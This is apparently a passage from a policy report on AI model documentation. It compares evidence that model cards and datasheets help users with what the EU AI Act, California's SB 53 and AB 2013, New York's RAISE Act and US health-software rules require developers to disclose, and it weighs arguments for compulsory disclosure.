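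| Cards added in | Models | Change in downloads | Change for models left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week of 7 November 2022 | 26 | +2.2% (−1.5% to 5.9%) | +2.4% |
| Week of 14 November 2022 | 16 | +29.0% (10.6% to 47.5%) | Not significant |

The first group showed no effect, but the second showed a large one. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first group, but the holiday fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, so it doesn't explain why the groups differed. The simple average across all 42 models is a rise of about 12%. The second group had only 16 models, so a few that happened to become popular could account for most of that rise.

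Downloads are also a poor measure of whether cards help people choose a model. A card that accurately describes a model's limits should sometimes reduce downloads, because some readers will learn that the model doesn't meet their needs. The smile detector's card, for example, would have been useful if a hotel chain had read it and decided not to use the program to measure guests' happiness.

The evidence for datasheets is slightly better. In a 2021 study, Karen Boyd gave machine-learning engineers a dataset with ethical problems, and those who also received a datasheet were more likely to notice the problems. Noticing a problem doesn't guarantee a better decision, however. The CRAI-MCF trial measured only which documents people preferred.

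Researchers could easily design a direct test of whether model cards help buyers choose a model. They could give buyers a job description and a leaderboard of several models, show half of the buyers the model cards too, and count how many in each half chose the model that performed best on the job. If 50% chose correctly without the cards and 65% with them, the study would need about 170 people in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Until someone runs such a study, the case for model cards depends mostly on the reasonable assumption that buyers will use relevant facts if they have them.

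### Three documents under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest documentation rules. They cover general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into products. The main provision, *Article 53* (European Commission text, as amended in July 2026), requires the developer, which the law calls the provider, to produce three documents.

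| Document | Who can read it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Technical file | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Design, training method, data, computing power, energy use and test results |
| Information for businesses | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Intended tasks, usage policy, licence, input limits, and the type and origin of the data |
| Training-data summary | Everyone | Datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data |

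Open-source models are exempt from the first two documents if the licence lets people use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information. Amazon's Ergo might not qualify, because some large companies need a separate agreement to offer it as a service. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable ones. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category.

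The second part of *Annex XI*, the list of minimum contents for the technical file (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute), applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers of these models must describe their tests in detail, including the metrics, the results and the methods for identifying limitations. This is the part of the file most like a model card's results section, but the public has no right to see it.

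The shop would receive the second document because it is building on somebody else's model. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, which don't include test results or error rates. Article 53 adds a general requirement that the information give businesses a "good understanding" of the model's capabilities and limitations. The shop could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires some test results, but the developer might reply that a paragraph of prose is enough.

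*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) analyses how the law divides duties between a model's developer, companies that fine-tune it, companies that build it into a product, and organisations that use the product. Model cards and system cards are among the tools that connect them. A company that fine-tunes a model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is substantial. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold of about a third of the computing power used for the original training. A shop that fine-tunes a model on its old chats would use far less.

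### The Code of Practice and its form

Article 53 requires developers to keep the documents up to date but gives few practical details. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies those details for companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must demonstrate another adequate way of complying.

The Code includes a Model Documentation Form with a date, a version number, and a box beside each field showing who may see the answer. The AI Office gets the exact number of parameters, while business customers get a range such as 100 billion to 500 billion. Energy use and the reasons for design choices go only to the authorities. Both the authorities and customers get the intended uses, data types and usage policy.

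Signatories have to update the form when the facts change, and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model goes on the market. If a customer needs further information to understand how the model will work in its product, the developer should normally provide it within 14 days. The shop could use this to ask whether anyone had tested the model on refunds, but not to make the developer run a new test.

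The form is easier to fill in than the original model card template. For intended uses, it recommends 200 words and accepts a description of either the model's purpose or the uses the developer forbids. A developer could therefore meet the requirement by listing prohibited uses, without reporting how well the model performs a task such as customer service.

Blankvoort and colleagues note that xAI signed the Code's chapter on security but not the one on transparency. A company that builds on Grok still has a legal right to the information in Annex XII, but xAI has not committed to providing it within 14 days of a request.

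### What the public gets to see

The training-data summary is the only one of the three documents that everyone can read, and no developer is exempt from it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must name the large public datasets and the crawlers that collected web pages, say whether they trained on users' conversations, and list the top 10% of the domains scraped. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

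The list is mainly for copyright holders and other people with legal rights over the data. A newspaper can search it for its own website. The owner of a small blog may learn nothing, because a domain outside the top 10% could be in the data without being listed. The summary is less helpful to the shop, which needs to know how many training examples were about refunds.

A developer must publish the summary when the model goes on the European market. If it trains the model further on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to publish a summary.

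When Blankvoort and colleagues searched in January 2026, they found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The duty to publish them had applied to new models for five months, but the Commission couldn't yet impose fines for breaches. Anthropic later published a summary for Claude Opus 5, possibly because of the threat of enforcement, but the AI Accountability Lab gave it mediocre marks.

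### Enforcement in Europe

The Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models and restrict their sale (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach 3% of a developer's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (European Commission, *Article 101*). They also apply to companies that give incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request.

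The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Customers can also prompt an investigation. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, describes a complaints channel for companies that think a developer's documentation is inadequate, and separate channels for the public and for whistleblowers.

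The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that screen job applicants, come closer to what Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Makers of these systems will have to give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July so that the rules for most high-risk systems will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The shop's refund tool probably won't count as high-risk.

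The Atlas's legal baseline was the European Commission's *Annex IV*, which lists the documentation for these systems. General-purpose models have their own lists in Annexes XI and XII, so a score of 80% in the Atlas does not mean a developer is 80% of the way to complying with the law.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer has to publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include:

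- the developer's website and a way to contact it
- the release date
- the languages and types of output the model supports
- its intended uses and any general restrictions on use

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. The law allows them to do this in a model card or system card. Anthropic's and OpenAI's cards are easily long enough to include these summaries, but a smaller developer above the threshold could meet the requirement in half a page without reporting any error rates.

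The law does not define a "substantially modified" model. Developers of products such as ChatGPT may update a model several times under one name. A developer that considers an update minor has no duty to publish a new report, even if the update lowers some scores.

Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe the nature of what they removed and keep the originals for five years. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, only from the large developers.

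Another California law, AB 2013, covers many more developers and requires something closer to a datasheet than to a model card. Since January 2026, developers that offer generative AI to the public have had to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, when they collected it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. When it takes effect on 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

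### Model cards in American hospitals

The American rule that most resembles the original model card covers electronic health record systems certified by the US Department of Health and Human Services, which issued the rule in 2024. From January 2025, developers had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. The facts include uses the developer advises against, how well the tool did in tests, whether anyone tested it on external data, and how the developer checked it for fairness.

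Clinicians can see the information in the software, but the public usually can't. Developers have to review and update it, and they must keep records of their compliance for ten years after certification. The penalty for not complying is loss of certification, which is serious because hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts in some Medicare payments. If a hospital adds another company's tool, the record system must have a place for the same information about that tool, but the record system's developer doesn't have to obtain it.

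In December 2025 the department proposed removing these requirements to reduce the burden on developers. A hospital should therefore check the current certification rules before it counts on receiving the information. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, included a sample model card in nonbinding draft guidance in January 2025.

The table compares the main duties. The health row describes the rule as issued in 2024.

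| Rule | Readers | When to update | How long to keep records | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical file and business information | Authorities; business customers | When the facts change | 10 years, under the Code | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU training-data summary | Public | Six-monthly after further training, or sooner | No period in Article 53 | The same |
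| California SB 53 | Public | With each new or substantially modified model | 5 years for blacked-out material | $1 million per violation |
| US health software rule | Clinicians who use the software | When necessary | 10 years | Loss of certification |

### The case for compulsion

When disclosure is voluntary, companies tend to disclose only as much as their competitors do. Five of the largest developers in the Index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) belong to the same industry group, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

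OpenAI accepted the disadvantage of going first when it published its image classifier's recall by racial group. A law can remove that disadvantage by requiring every seller to report the same figures, which would also let buyers compare them. None of the laws described here requires such reporting for an image classifier like OpenAI's.

Trade secrecy is the most common objection. In December 2025 xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal valuable secrets about its training data. The argument has some merit, since a rival that knew which sources a developer used, and in what proportions, could save a lot of money on experiments. Under the European form, only officials receive the sensitive details, and they must keep them confidential, which addresses the concern fairly well. IBM's 95 points also suggest that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business,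 although IBM may have less to lose than a frontier developer.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker for test results. Anyone who can buy access to a model can measure its error rates, so a card tells a competitor little that it couldn't find out itself. Yet the laws on general-purpose models require a lot of information about training data, where secrecy is most valuable, and very little public information about error rates, which would be more useful to the shop's buyer.

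Liability is a harder problem, because plaintiffs can use a published weakness as evidence. If the law requires developers to publish only the tests they have run, their safest response is to run fewer tests. A better rule would also specify which tests to run, so that developers couldn't avoid disclosure by not testing. California's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith also helps, because developers don't risk a penalty under SB 53 for an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

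Box-ticking is more likely when a rule lists topics without specifying what counts as an answer. "Customer support" would be an acceptable entry for intended use in both California and Europe, but the shop couldn't act on it. Rules can require more specific facts, such as the number of test items and the errors of each kind, but someone still has to check the answers.

How often authorities check and how heavily they fine false answers will probably matter more than the length of the form. If a developer with a turnover of €20 billion has a 5% chance of being caught, its expected fine for one violation is at most $50,000 in California but could reach €30 million in Europe. Thorough tests can easily cost more than $50,000, so the California penalty alone is too small to make careful work worthwhile for a developer that thinks only about fines.
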